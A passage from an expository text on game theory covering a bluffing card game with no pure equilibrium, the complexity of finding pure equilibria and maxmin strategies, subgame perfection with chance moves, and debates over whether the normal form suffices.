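Some tables have no cell with both payoffs marked. In Matching Pennies, the loser would always rather have shown the other side of the coin.

A finite game with perfect information always has at least one pure Nash equilibrium, with or without chance moves. Backward induction proves this by constructing one. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960) calls the result Kuhn's theorem and reports that it also holds under much more general conditions on the structure of the game.

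Without perfect information, a pure equilibrium may not exist. The entry game still has two when the incumbent can't see demand, but a card game with one hidden card may have none.

### A card game with no pure equilibrium

Two players each put 1 into a pot. Player 1 draws a card, which is High or Low with probability 1/2 each, and looks at it without showing player 2. Player 1 then either folds, which gives player 2 the pot, or bets by adding 1. After a bet, player 2 either folds, which gives player 1 the pot, or calls by adding 1. After a call, player 1 wins the pot if the card is High, and player 2 wins it if the card is Low.

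Player 1 therefore loses 1 by folding and wins 1 if player 2 folds. After a call, player 1 wins 2 with a High card and loses 2 with a Low one. Player 1 has four plans, because the action can depend on the card. Player 2 has only two, because a bet looks the same whichever card is behind it. The table shows player 1's average winnings, which are also player 2's average losses:

| Player 1's plan | Player 2 calls | Player 2 folds |
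|---|---|---|
| Always bet | 0 | 1 |
| Bet only with High | 1/2 | 0 |
| Bet only with Low | −3/2 | 0 |
| Never bet | −1 | −1 |

For example, if player 1 bets only with High and player 2 calls, player 1 wins 2 half the time and loses 1 half the time, so player 1's expected payoff is 1/2.

We can rule out the bottom two rows at once, since always betting does better than either of them whatever player 2 does. In the other four cells, one player always wants to change:

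- If player 1 always bets and player 2 calls, player 1 does better by betting only with High, for 1/2 instead of 0.
- If player 1 bets only with High, player 2 does better by folding, which reduces the average loss from 1/2 to 0.
- If player 2 folds, player 1 does better by always betting, for 1 instead of 0.
- If player 1 always bets, player 2 does better by calling, which reduces the average loss from 1 to 0.

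This leads back to the start, so the game has no pure equilibrium. With a pure plan, player 1 can guarantee an average of at most 0, while player 2 can limit their average loss to 1/2 by calling. When one player's gain is the other's loss, a pure equilibrium exists only if these two numbers are equal, so this also rules one out.

### The mixed equilibrium

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has an equilibrium if the players can use mixed strategies. The proof assigns to each combination of mixed strategies the set of combinations made up of best replies to it. Any mixture of best replies is also a best reply, and expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, so Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some combination belongs to its own set. That combination is an equilibrium because each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'.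 The argument needs mixed strategies because a mixture of two different pure strategies is not itself pure.

In the card game, player 1 mixes "always bet" with "bet only with High". Let b be the probability of "always bet", which is also the probability that player 1 bluffs (bets with a Low card). Player 2 loses (1 − b)/2 on average by calling and b by folding. Player 2 is willing to randomise only if these losses are equal, so b = 1/3.

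Let c be the probability that player 2 calls. Player 1 wins 1 − c on average by always betting and c/2 by betting only with High. These are equal when c = 2/3, and player 1 then wins 1/3 on average. No other equilibrium exists, because player 1 never uses the bottom two rows and neither player can use a pure strategy.

We can check the answer on the tree. The probability that player 1 has a High card and bets is 1/2, and the probability that player 1 has a Low card and bets is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. After a bet, the card is therefore High with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4. Calling gives player 2 an expected payoff of 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1, the same as folding. Bluffing with a Low card gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 2 = −1, also the same as folding.

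If the bet is k instead of 1, the same equations give

- probability of bluffing: k/(k + 2)
- probability of calling: 2/(k + 2)
- player 1's average winnings: k/(k + 2)

With a bet of 2, for instance, all three numbers are 1/2. A larger bet makes calling riskier, so player 2 calls less often and player 1 can bluff more.

Randomising is necessary because player 2 cannot see the card. If player 2 could see it, the game would have perfect information and a pure equilibrium in which player 1 bets only with High, and player 2 folds against High and calls against Low. Player 1 would then win nothing on average.

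### Searching a large game

We can mark the table by hand for a game this small, but the table can be exponentially larger than the tree. Computer scientists have therefore asked whether a program can find a pure equilibrium directly from the tree in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the tree. In games with hidden information, the answer depends on whether there are chance moves, even if the players have perfect recall.

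Blair, Mutchler and van Lent (1996), in *Perfect Recall and Pruning in Games with Imperfect Information*, proved that finding a pure equilibrium in games with perfect recall and more than one player is NP-hard, even if we know that one exists. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems, including many in scheduling and packing, for which nobody has found one. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, credit Blair and colleagues with showing that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard, even when one player's gain is the other's loss. That proof relies heavily on chance moves.

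Checking a proposed equilibrium is much easier, because each player faces a one-player game once the other players' strategies are fixed. Blair and colleagues describe an algorithm by Wilson that solves such games in time proportional to the size of the tree if the player has perfect recall.

Hansen and colleagues showed that in any two-player game with perfect recall and no chance moves, a program can list every ending that some pure equilibrium leads to, in time proportional to the size of the tree. For each ending, the program checks whether each player can choose actions off the path to that ending so that the other player has nothing to gain by leaving the path.

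Take the entry game in which neither firm sees demand, with the draw replaced by its expected payoffs. It has three endings:

- Out (1, 8) passes the test. The incumbent can respond to entry by fighting, which would give the entrant −2.
- In, Share (4, 3) also passes. The entrant would get only 1 by staying out, and the incumbent only 2.5 by fighting.
- In, Fight (−2, 2.5) fails, because the entrant can get 1 by staying out.

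### One path or several

To find how low an opponent can force a player's payoff, Hansen and colleagues assume that the opponent sees everything, which lets the program work backwards through the tree. At each of the opponent's moves, the program takes the worst result for the player. At each of the player's information sets, it finds each action's worst result over all the points in the set and picks the action whose worst result is best.

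Without chance moves, extra information doesn't help an opponent against a pure strategy. Two pure strategies determine a single path through the tree, and with perfect recall that path crosses each of the opponent's information sets at most once. An opponent who can't see everything can therefore plan in advance to take the same actions along that path and do just as well.

With chance moves, two pure strategies can lead to several paths, and the argument fails. When player 1 always bets in the card game, play follows one path for each card. Both paths cross the same information set, so player 2 has to either call against both cards or fold against both, which guarantees player 1 an average of 0. If player 2 could see the card, folding against High and calling against Low would bring player 1's average down to 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 2 = −1/2.

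Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, use the Subset Sum problem to show why several paths make the search hard. In this problem, we have a list of whole numbers and must decide whether some of them add up to exactly a target k. It is NP-hard, and Li and colleagues turn it into a game:

1. Chance draws one of the n numbers, each with probability 1/n.
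2. Player 1 sees the number j and chooses to include it or leave it out.
3. Player 2, who has seen neither the number nor the choice, picks one of two payment rules. Under rule A, player 1 gets n × j for including the number and 0 for leaving it out. Under rule B, player 1 gets 2k − n × j for including it and 2k for leaving it out.

A pure strategy for player 1 is a choice of which numbers to include. If the included numbers add up to S, player 1's expected payoff is S under rule A and 2k − S under rule B. The smaller of the two is at most k, and it equals k only if S = k. So player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of k with a pure strategy exactly when some of the numbers add up to k.

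Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 6. If the target is 9, player 1 can guarantee 9 by including 3 and 6. If the target is 10, no selection works. The best player 1 can guarantee is then 9, for example by including 5 and 6, which give 11 under rule A and 9 under rule B.

Player 1 can avoid the difficulty by randomising. The three numbers add up to 14, so including each with probability 10/14 gives an expected payoff of 14 × 10/14 = 10 under rule A and 20 − 10 = 10 under rule B. More generally, in a zero-sum game, a player with perfect recall can find the best mixed strategy quickly, for instance with the sequence form.

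In two-player games without chance moves where the players' interests are not opposed, Hansen and colleagues' method finds the pure equilibria quickly, but they note that finding a mixed one is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find it.

### Results on pure guarantees

A player's pure maxmin value is the most they can guarantee with a pure strategy. Li and colleagues give several reasons for studying it even though mixed strategies can often guarantee more. A pure strategy is easier to predict and verify, which matters in safety-critical systems. Players also can't always randomise, for example if each strategy requires them to buy equipment in advance.

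Li and colleagues brought together the known results on how hard it is to decide whether this value reaches a given threshold, and filled in the gaps. "Hidden information" in the table means that a player may not see every move but has perfect recall:

| Player whose guarantee we want | No chance moves | Chance moves, opponent sees everything | Chance moves, opponent has hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
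| Sees everything | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Has hidden information | Fast | NP-complete | NP-complete |

NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems whose proposed solutions we can check quickly. The Subset Sum game belongs in the top right cell. If player 2 secretly picks the payment rule first, player 2 sees everything and player 1 doesn't, which moves the game to the bottom middle cell without changing any payoffs.

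Even without chance moves, hidden information can make the problem hard if a player is a team whose members can't share what they know. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. In their game, the opponent picks two points, which may be the same, and shows one to each of two team members. Each member names a colour without consulting the other. The team loses only if they name different colours for the same point or the same colour for connected points. The team can guarantee a win exactly when the network can be coloured, and deciding whether it can is NP-complete.

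The difficulty also arises when each player moves only once. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game of Harsanyi's kind, in which chance deals the players private types, has a pure equilibrium. This is true even if the game is symmetric and has only two players.

### Correlated equilibrium

Chance moves have a similar effect on correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends actions to the players and nobody gains by ignoring the advice. *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) gives a version for game trees. The mediator draws a recommendation for every information set before the game starts, and a player learns each one only on reaching that information set. For two players with perfect recall and no chance moves, a reasonably small set of constraints describes all such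 equilibria. With chance moves, no such description is possible unless P = NP. Hansen and colleagues write that von Stengel and Forges thought this might be the first solution concept that chance moves make hard, and they offer pure maxmin strategies as a simpler example.

Chance moves that both players see do not cause this problem. Farina and Sandholm (2020), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, showed that a program can then quickly find the best correlated equilibrium by a given criterion, such as the players' total payoff. If some chance moves are hidden, finding the best one is NP-hard in general, but finding any correlated equilibrium is still fast, as Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games*. Their algorithm finds the best one in time that grows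 exponentially only with a measure of the complexity of the game's information structure.

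## Finding the subgame perfect equilibria

Two of the entry game's three pure Nash equilibria, (Out, FS) and (Out, FF), depend on plans the incumbent would not want to carry out. Subgame perfection removes them by requiring a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that we can treat as a game on its own.

### Subgames

In a game with perfect information, a subgame starts after every history that does not end the game. The subgame after a history h contains everything that can still happen, that is, every sequence h′ for which (h, h′) is a history of the full game. The players to move, the payoffs and the chance probabilities stay the same. The entry game has four subgames:

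- the whole game
- the part after In, which starts with the chance move
- the part after (In, High), where the incumbent chooses
- the part after (In, Low), where the incumbent chooses

A strategy for the whole game includes a strategy for each subgame, made up of the actions it prescribes there. A strategy profile is a subgame perfect equilibrium if these actions form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, with expected utilities calculated from the start of that subgame. The profile (Out, FS) is not subgame perfect. In the subgame after In, only the incumbent has decisions to make, and its expected utility is 2 from FS but 3.5 from SF. This rules out the profile even though the subgame is never reached when the entrant plays Out.

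Fewer histories start a subgame when information is hidden from players. Bonanno sets two conditions. The starting history must be the only one in its information set, so that the player who moves there knows which history has been reached. The subgame must also contain either all or none of the histories in each information set. A chance move always meets the first condition, because chance has no information sets.

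Subgames that start with a chance move are easy to overlook. Osborne and Rubinstein define subgame perfection by a condition on the histories where a player moves, then give an equivalent version that covers every history. With perfect information, the two versions agree even if there are chance moves. The payoff after a chance move is an average of the payoffs in the subgames that follow, so a player who can't improve their payoff in any of those subgames can't improve the average. With hidden information, we need the version that covers every history.

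### Backward induction

Backward induction gives each player i a value V_i(h) at every history h, starting from the endings:

1. If the game is over after h, then V_i(h) is the utility u_i(h).
2. If player j moves at h, choose an action a that gives player j the highest value V_j(h, a). Every player's value at h is then their value after that action.
3. If chance moves at h, every player's value is the average V_i(h) = Σ_a f_c(a|h) · V_i(h, a).

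For the entry game this takes four calculations:

| History | Who moves | Calculation | Entrant's value | Incumbent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (In, High) | Incumbent | Share gives 5, Fight gives 3 | 6 | 5 |
| (In, Low) | Incumbent | Share gives 1, Fight gives 2 | −2 | 2 |
| In | Chance | Average of the two rows above | 2 | 3.5 |
| Start | Entrant | Out gives 1, In gives 2 | 2 | 3.5 |

The choices are Share after High, Fight after Low, and In at the start, so the only subgame perfect equilibrium is (In, SF).

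The section *Extensive Form of a Game* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* uses the same recursion to evaluate a given strategy profile. At each player's move, the recursion takes the action in that player's strategy instead of the best one. This quickly computes one cell of the normal form.

A tree can contain several chance moves. In an example from *Extensive Games* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2019), player 1 chooses A or B. After A, chance picks payoffs of (0, 6) or (2, 2) with probability 1/2 each, so A is worth (1, 4). After B, chance gives player 2 a choice between (0, 3) and (2, 2) with probability 1/3, or between (4, 1) and (3, 3) with probability 2/3. Player 2 takes (0, 3) in the first case and (3, 3) in the second. B is therefore worth 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 3 = 2 to player 1, who chooses it over A.

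The incumbent can see demand, so we have to find its best action in each state and then average the resulting payoffs. If we instead compared its average payoff from sharing with its average payoff from fighting, we would conclude that it always shares, which is right only for an incumbent that can't see demand.

Another mistake is to replace the chance move with its most likely result. Suppose High demand has probability 0.6 and staying out is worth 3 to the entrant. If we assumed High demand, In would appear to be worth 6, but its expected utility is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.8, so the entrant should stay out.

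### Checking one action at a time

Checking the definition directly means comparing whole strategies in every subgame, and with thirty levels of demand the incumbent has more than a billion strategies. By the one-deviation property, a profile in a finite game with perfect information is a subgame perfect equilibrium if and only if no player can gain, in any subgame that starts with their own move, by changing only that move. Checking this condition takes thirty comparisons for the incumbent and one for the entrant.

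Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* traces the principle to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming, which concerns one person's decisions over time. The principle carries over to games because each player faces a one-person problem once we fix the other players' strategies. Osborne and Rubinstein prove it for games without chance moves and leave the extension to chance moves as an exercise. It can be done as follows.

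A subgame perfect equilibrium allows no profitable change of any kind, so one direction is immediate. For the other direction, suppose s* is not subgame perfect. Then in some subgame a player i has a strategy that earns more than s*_i against the other players' strategies in s*. Among such strategies, let s_i be one that differs from s*_i at the fewest histories, and let h* be a longest history at which they differ. After h*, the two strategies prescribe the same actions.

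Now undo the change at h*, and call the resulting strategy s′_i. Player i's expected utility in the subgame has the form

X + π · W,

where π is the probability of reaching h*, W is the expected utility from h* onwards, and X is the contribution of all the endings that do not pass through h*. Undoing the change affects only W, because π depends on earlier actions and X on other branches.

Suppose the change at h* did not raise W. Then undoing it does not lower W, so it does not lower the total, since an average never falls when one of its parts rises or stays the same. Therefore s′_i also earns more than s*_i. But s′_i differs from s*_i at one history fewer than s_i does, which contradicts the choice of s_i. (If s_i had only one change, s′_i would be s*_i, which can't earn more than itself.) So the change at h* raises W, and player i can gain in the subgame that starts at h* by changing one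 action, which completes the proof.

Without chance moves, π is always 0 or 1. With them, changes on several branches can affect the expected payoff at once. For example, an incumbent that switches from FS to SF after entry raises its average payoff from 2 to 3.5. Undoing the change after Low gives SS, which earns 3. This is still more than 2, so the remaining change is profitable by itself, because sharing when demand is High gives 5 instead of 3.

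We have to evaluate each change in the subgame that starts where the change is made, not from the beginning of the game. Suppose a player can stop and get 1, or continue and then choose Left for 0 or Right for 2. The plan "stop, and choose Left if I continue" gives 1. No single change improves on this from the beginning of the game, because continuing leads to Left and a payoff of 0, and switching to Right has no effect if the player stops. But in the subgame after continuing, switching to Right raises the payoff from 0 to 2.

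Hidden information can remove that subgame. If chance first draws a card that the player never sees, each of the player's information sets contains two histories, and the only subgame is the whole game. The player then can't gain by changing one action, but can by changing both. *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (2023) handles this by dividing a game into pieces and letting a player change all their actions within one piece. Under certain conditions, a profile is a subgame perfect equilibrium if no player can gain from such a change.

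### Why an equilibrium exists

In a finite game with perfect information, backward induction always produces a strategy profile, because the game has a longest history to start from and every player has a best action among finitely many. The profile passes the one-deviation test because each action is a best one given what follows it. So every such game has a subgame perfect equilibrium in pure strategies, with or without chance moves.

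Backward induction also finds all the pure subgame perfect equilibria if we repeat it for every way of breaking ties. Each action in such an equilibrium is optimal given the equilibrium play that follows, so some way of breaking ties produces it. In infinite games, however, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger point out that a strategy profile can satisfy the backward induction criterion without being subgame perfect.

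### Chance results with probability zero

If a player can gain g by changing strategy in a subgame that play reaches with probability π, the change raises the player's expected utility in the whole game by π · g. A Nash equilibrium therefore rules out such gains only in subgames where π is positive.

Usually π is zero because some player's strategy avoids the subgame, but it can also be zero because of chance. If Low demand has probability zero in the entry game, there are four pure Nash equilibria: (In, SS), (In, SF), (Out, FS) and (Out, FF). The incumbent's plan for Low demand doesn't affect its expected payoff, so SS is as good as SF. Subgame perfection still requires the better action after (In, Low), which is Fight, so (In, SS) is not subgame perfect. The only subgame perfect equilibrium is (In, SF).

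The difference matters if the zero probability of Low demand is only an estimate. If the true probability were 1 in 1,000, SF would earn the incumbent 0.001 more than SS when the entrant comes in, so (In, SS) would no longer be a Nash equilibrium, but (In, SF) still would be.

We can also use chance to turn subgame perfection into an ordinary Nash condition. Suppose a new chance move starts play at the beginning of the entry game with probability 0.97, and at In, (In, High) and (In, Low) with probability 0.01 each. The firms must use the same plan wherever play starts. If the entrant's plan is to stay out, an incumbent with the plan FF gains by switching to sharing after High. Its expected gain is 0.01 × 2 from play starting at (In, High) plus 0.01 × 1/2 × 2 from play starting at In, or 0.03 in total. So (Out, FF) is not a Nash equilibrium of the new game.

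The same is true in general. Every history in the new game has positive probability, so a profitable change at any single history raises the player's overall expected payoff. By the one-deviation property, the Nash equilibria of the new game are exactly the subgame perfect equilibria of the old one. *A four-person chess-like game without Nash equilibria in pure stationary strategies* (2014) uses a similar equivalence, with one added chance position.

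### Play after a surprise

Subgame perfection assumes that players still expect rational behaviour after a move that a rational player would not have made. This assumption causes no problem in the entry game, because the incumbent's best response to entry depends only on demand, not on why the entrant came in.

Backward induction is harder to accept in the chain-store game, where competitors in K cities decide one after another whether to enter. The chain-store has no reason to fight in the last city, so the last competitor enters. Fighting in the second-to-last city would therefore deter nobody, and the same argument applies back to the first city. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, every competitor enters and the chain-store never fights. Osborne and Rubinstein find this convincing for a few cities but not for many, because a competitor who has seen the chain-store fight repeatedly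 would still have to expect it to cooperate. They suggest a game in which the competitors are unsure of the chain-store's motives. A chance move at the start could represent this by selecting, with some small probability, a chain-store that prefers to fight.

### Ties between lotteries

A finite game without chance moves has only one subgame perfect equilibrium if no player is indifferent between any two endings. Apt and Simon (2021), in *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, require only that each player who moves has a different payoff for every ending that can still follow. If each later subgame has a single equilibrium, different actions lead to different endings, so one action must be strictly best.

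With chance moves, a game can have more than one pure subgame perfect equilibrium even when no two endings give a player the same payoff, because different actions can have the same expected payoff. For example, suppose a single player chooses between 2 for certain and an even chance of 1 or 3. Both actions have an expected payoff of 2, so each is a subgame perfect equilibrium.

The entry game can have the same problem. Suppose High demand has probability 3/8, and the entrant's payoff from a fight with High demand is lowered to −3 so that neither firm is indifferent between any two endings. Against SF, In and Out both give the entrant an expected payoff of 1, so (In, SF) and (Out, SF) are both subgame perfect. The incumbent's expected payoff is 3/8 × 5 + 5/8 × 2 = 3.125 if the entrant comes in and 8 if it stays out.

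The subgame perfect equilibrium is unique if no tie appears at any player's move during backward induction. Ties are fragile. For example, a tiny change in the probability of High demand would break this one. But Megiddo (2023) argues in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information* that we can't dismiss ties for that reason. An indifferent player's choice can matter a great deal to the other players, and their reactions can matter to the indifferent player.

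Suppose the incumbent can sell its business before the game starts, which gives it 5 and the entrant 0. If the incumbent expects the entrant to come in, it sells, because keeping the business would give it only 3.125 on average. If it expects the entrant to stay out, it keeps the business and the entrant gets 1. The entrant is indifferent between coming in and staying out when its turn comes, but it does better if the incumbent expects it to stay out. There is a sale if the probability of High demand is slightly above 3/8 and none if it is slightly below. Megiddo proposes breaking ties by refining the idea of rationality to take account of the other players' utilities, for example through tit-for-tat.

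### When demand is hidden

If the incumbent must respond without seeing demand, (In, Share) and (Out, Fight) are both Nash equilibria at p = 1/2. The histories (In, High) and (In, Low) share an information set, so neither starts a subgame. The only subgames are the whole game and the one that starts with the chance move after In.

In the subgame that starts at the chance move, the incumbent's expected payoff is 3 from Share and 2.5 from Fight, so subgame perfection requires Share. The entrant then chooses In, and the only subgame perfect equilibrium is (In, Share). If we looked for subgames only at nodes where a player moves, we would find just the whole game and wrongly count (Out, Fight) as subgame perfect.

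For other probabilities of High demand, the subgame perfect equilibria are:

| Probability of High demand | Incumbent sees demand | Incumbent does not see demand |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | (Out, SF) | (Out, Fight) |
| Between 1/3 and 3/8 | (Out, SF) | (In, Share) |
| Above 3/8 | (In, SF) | (In, Share) |

(Out, Fight) survives below 1/3 because the threat to fight is then credible.

Bonanno describes a general procedure for games with hidden information. We find a Nash equilibrium of a smallest subgame, replace the subgame with the equilibrium payoffs, and repeat until no smaller subgames are left. If a subgame has several equilibria, we have to repeat the procedure for each equilibrium. If a subgame has no pure equilibrium, the whole game has no subgame perfect equilibrium in pure strategies. Bonanno credits Selten with the result that every finite game has at least one subgame perfect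 equilibrium if players can randomise.

### Games with only one subgame

In the card game where player 1 may bluff, subgame perfection doesn't rule out any Nash equilibria, because the only subgame is the whole game. Player 2 can't tell whether player 1 has bet with a High or a Low card, so a subgame can't contain one of player 2's two decisions without the other. No subgame can therefore start after the draw of a card or at either of player 2's decisions. The game's mixed Nash equilibrium is thus also subgame perfect.

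Bonanno gives an example in which implausible plans remain subgame perfect for this reason. Three envelopes contain $100, $200 and $300, and each player gets one at random. Player 1 looks inside and either passes or proposes a trade, and player 2, who has not looked, says yes or no. If both care only about their average winnings, there are six pure Nash equilibria, and player 2 refuses to trade in all of them. In one, player 1 proposes a trade even with the $300 envelope, which is safe only because player 2 will refuse. All six are subgame perfect. Bonanno considers two of them the most plausible, those in which player 1 proposes a trade with $100 and passes with $300.

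The subgame in the hidden-demand game also disappears if chance draws demand before the entrant moves and neither firm sees it. (Out, Fight) is then subgame perfect at p = 1/2, although fighting is still the worse response to entry. Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, adds beliefs about which point in each information set play has reached, and requires every player's strategy to be best given those beliefs. An entrant that has not seen demand can't reveal anything about it by entering, so the incumbent must believe that High demand has probability 1/2, and therefore shares.

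## What the normal form leaves out

We needed the entry game's tree to find its subgame perfect equilibrium. Game theorists disagree about whether the normal form therefore omits something that matters to rational players.

### Two games with one table

Suppose that each firm gives an umpire its plan without seeing the other's, and the umpire then plays the game for them. The entrant chooses Out or In, and the incumbent chooses SS, SF, FS or FF. The expected payoffs are the same as in the table we built for the original game.

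We can draw this game as a tree in which the entrant moves first and the incumbent then chooses one of its four plans without knowing the entrant's choice. Demand is drawn last, so we can replace the draw with its expected payoffs. The incumbent's two decision points, after Out and after In, share an information set, so the only subgame is the whole game. All three pure Nash equilibria, (In, SF), (Out, FS) and (Out, FF), are therefore subgame perfect. In the original game, only (In, SF) is subgame perfect. Since the two games have the same table but different subgame perfect equilibria, no method that uses the table alone can find the subgame perfect equilibria of both.

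The table still gives the incumbent a reason not to choose FF. If the entrant stays out, SF and FF both give the incumbent 8, but if the entrant comes in, SF gives 3.5 and FF only 2.5. If the incumbent thought there was even a 1% chance of entry, it would gain 0.01 on average by choosing SF over FF. SF weakly dominates the other three plans, meaning that it never does worse than any of them and sometimes does better. If we delete those plans, the entrant faces SF and comes in, which is the same equilibrium that backward induction gives.

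The result depends on both envelopes staying sealed. If the entrant could read the incumbent's card before choosing, the incumbent would write FS or FF, the entrant would stay out, and the incumbent would get 8. That game has a larger table because the entrant has 16 strategies, each giving a response to all four cards.

### The case for the table and the case for the tree

Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, defend the normal form. They accept that games have an order of moves and that backward induction is a valid argument. But they argue that a player who had to choose a whole plan in advance could think through everything that would matter during play, and that these considerations would affect the player's incentives in the same way. Quesada (2001), in *The normal form is not sufficient*, calls this view the "sufficiency of the normal form principle"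 and opposes it. According to Myerson, the traditional defence of the principle goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern.

Selten also rejected the principle, on the ground that moving from the tree to the table loses information. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss this disagreement using a game in which player 1 either takes Out, for payoffs of (5, 4), or goes in. Once in, player 1 chooses U or D while player 2 chooses L, C or R:

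| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| In, U | 8, 5 | 0, 0 | 6, 3 |
| In, D | 0, 0 | 7, 6 | 6, 3 |

Every equilibrium of the subgame after In gives player 1 at least 6, so subgame perfection rules out Out. In the table, however, Out is part of a Nash equilibrium in which player 2 plays L and C with probability 1/2 each. Player 1 would then get only 4 from going in and playing U, or 3.5 from going in and playing D. No pure strategy in the table is dominated, so deleting dominated strategies does not eliminate this equilibrium. In Selten's view, the tree and the table describe different games, and Out might be reasonable in the game the table describes.

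But the table contains another reason to doubt Out, which is a best reply only if player 2 plays both L and C with positive probability. After entry, L and C give player 2 the same expected payoff only if player 1 chooses U with probability 6/11. That payoff is 30/11, or about 2.7, while R gives 3. A player 2 who saw any chance of entry would therefore never mix L with C.

We can also recover some of the tree's structure from the table. *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games* (Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson, 1993) defines subgames and information sets for the reduced normal form and uses them to state versions of subgame perfection and sequential equilibrium. In the entry game's table, for example, the incumbent's payoffs are all equal in the Out row, so its choice matters only if the entrant comes in. If we treat the In row as a game of its own, the incumbent has to choose SF, as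 it does in the subgame after In.

Hillas and Kohlberg limit their claim to which behaviour is self-enforcing, meaning that nobody who expects it has a reason to depart from it. They do not claim that people would actually play two games with the same table in the same way. One reason they might not is that players can learn different things from the two games. In the original entry game, entrants who always stay out never learn what the incumbents would have done, but they would learn it if the umpire opened the envelopes after every round. *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models* (2022) shows more generally that the outcomes of learning can change when a game's normal form replaces its tree, because players then see each other's whole strategies.

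### A lottery that changes the answer

In *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1986), Kohlberg and Mertens argue that a good solution should satisfy three conditions: backward induction, iterated dominance and invariance. Iterated dominance means that deleting dominated strategies should not invalidate the solution. Invariance means that games with the same reduced normal form should have the same solution. Their reduced form also leaves out any strategy that duplicates a mixture of others, so it is what Slantchev calls the fully reduced normal form.

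One of their examples shows how much invariance adds to backward induction. Player 1 can take Out, which gives both players 2, or go in. Once in, player 1 chooses T or B and player 2 chooses L or R at the same time. The first three rows of this table are the game's reduced normal form:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| In, T | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| In, B | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |
| In, X | 2.5, 1.75 | 1.5, 1.5 |

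Without the last row, the subgame after In has two pure equilibria, (T, L) and (B, R). If the players expect (T, L), player 1 goes in and gets 4. If they expect (B, R), player 1 would get only 1 by going in, so player 1 takes Out. Both outcomes are subgame perfect.

Now suppose player 1 has a third option after going in, a lottery X that pays both players their Out payoffs with probability 3/4 and plays T with probability 1/4. Against L, X gives player 1 an expected payoff of 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 = 2.5, and we can calculate the other payoffs in the last row the same way.

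In the new subgame, X gives player 1 a higher payoff than B against either L or R, so player 1 never chooses B. Player 2 does better with L against both T and X. Player 1's best reply to L is T, so the subgame's only equilibrium is (T, L), which gives player 1 a higher payoff than Out. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, player 1 now goes in and plays T, and player 2 plays L.

Yet X gives player 1 no new possibility in the game as a whole. Player 1 could already randomize before the first move, choosing Out with probability 3/4 and "In, T" with probability 1/4. This gives the same payoffs as X against either of player 2's strategies. Someone who accepts invariance must therefore treat the two games alike and reject Out in the original game too.

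Someone who thinks the tree matters can reply that X does add something after player 1 has gone in. In the original game, going in gives up the payoff of 2 for good, but with X, player 1 still has a chance of getting it. The subgames differ in which options are still open, and the table does not show which options are open at each point.

The result also depends on the lottery's probabilities. Suppose X yields the Out payoffs with probability λ and the payoffs from T otherwise. Against R, player 1's expected payoff from X is 2λ, which is more than B's payoff of 1 only if λ is above 1/2. For any λ between 1/2 and 1, the argument works as before. If λ is 1/2 or less, (B, R) is still an equilibrium of the subgame, so Out remains subgame perfect.

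### What going in reveals

We can also reject Out without adding a lottery. Player 1 gives up a certain payoff of 2 by going in. Since B gives at most 1, player 2 should conclude that player 1 intends to play T, and should reply with L. This is forward induction, which uses a player's past choices to predict later ones. Hillas and Kohlberg report that in every example they have examined, backward induction combined with invariance gives the same results as forward induction.

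Gul and Pearce (1992) show in *Forward Induction and Public Randomization* that a different chance move can undermine this reasoning. In their example, player 1 can end the game with a payoff of 7 or continue to a subgame with two equilibria, one that pays player 1 10 and another that pays 1. They add a random draw that both players see after player 1 continues. If the players use the draw to choose the better equilibrium with probability 2/3 and the worse one with probability 1/3, continuing pays 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 1 = 7, the same as ending the game.

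The same method works in the game above. After player 1 goes in, a public draw selects (T, L) with probability 1/3 and (B, R) with probability 2/3. Going in then gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, the same as Out. Player 2 can no longer infer that player 1 intends to play T, because an indifferent player 1 might go in and follow the draw. Player 1 can even go in with a small probability in equilibrium, so that player 2 has no unexpected move to interpret. Gul and Pearce extend the argument to a broad class of multi-period games in which everyone sees what happened in earlier periods.

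If player 1 could choose X after the public draw, (T, L) would again be the subgame's only equilibrium. But X would no longer duplicate a mixture of player 1's existing plans. Player 1 chooses between Out and In before the draw, so no mixture of those plans lets player 1 go in for certain and still receive the Out payoffs only when the draw selects (B, R).

### Sets of equilibria

Backward induction and invariance can conflict if a solution must be a single equilibrium. Kohlberg and Mertens show this with another game. Player 1 can choose Out, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of −1. If player 1 goes in, the two play Matching Pennies, and player 1 wins if the coins match. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets −2.

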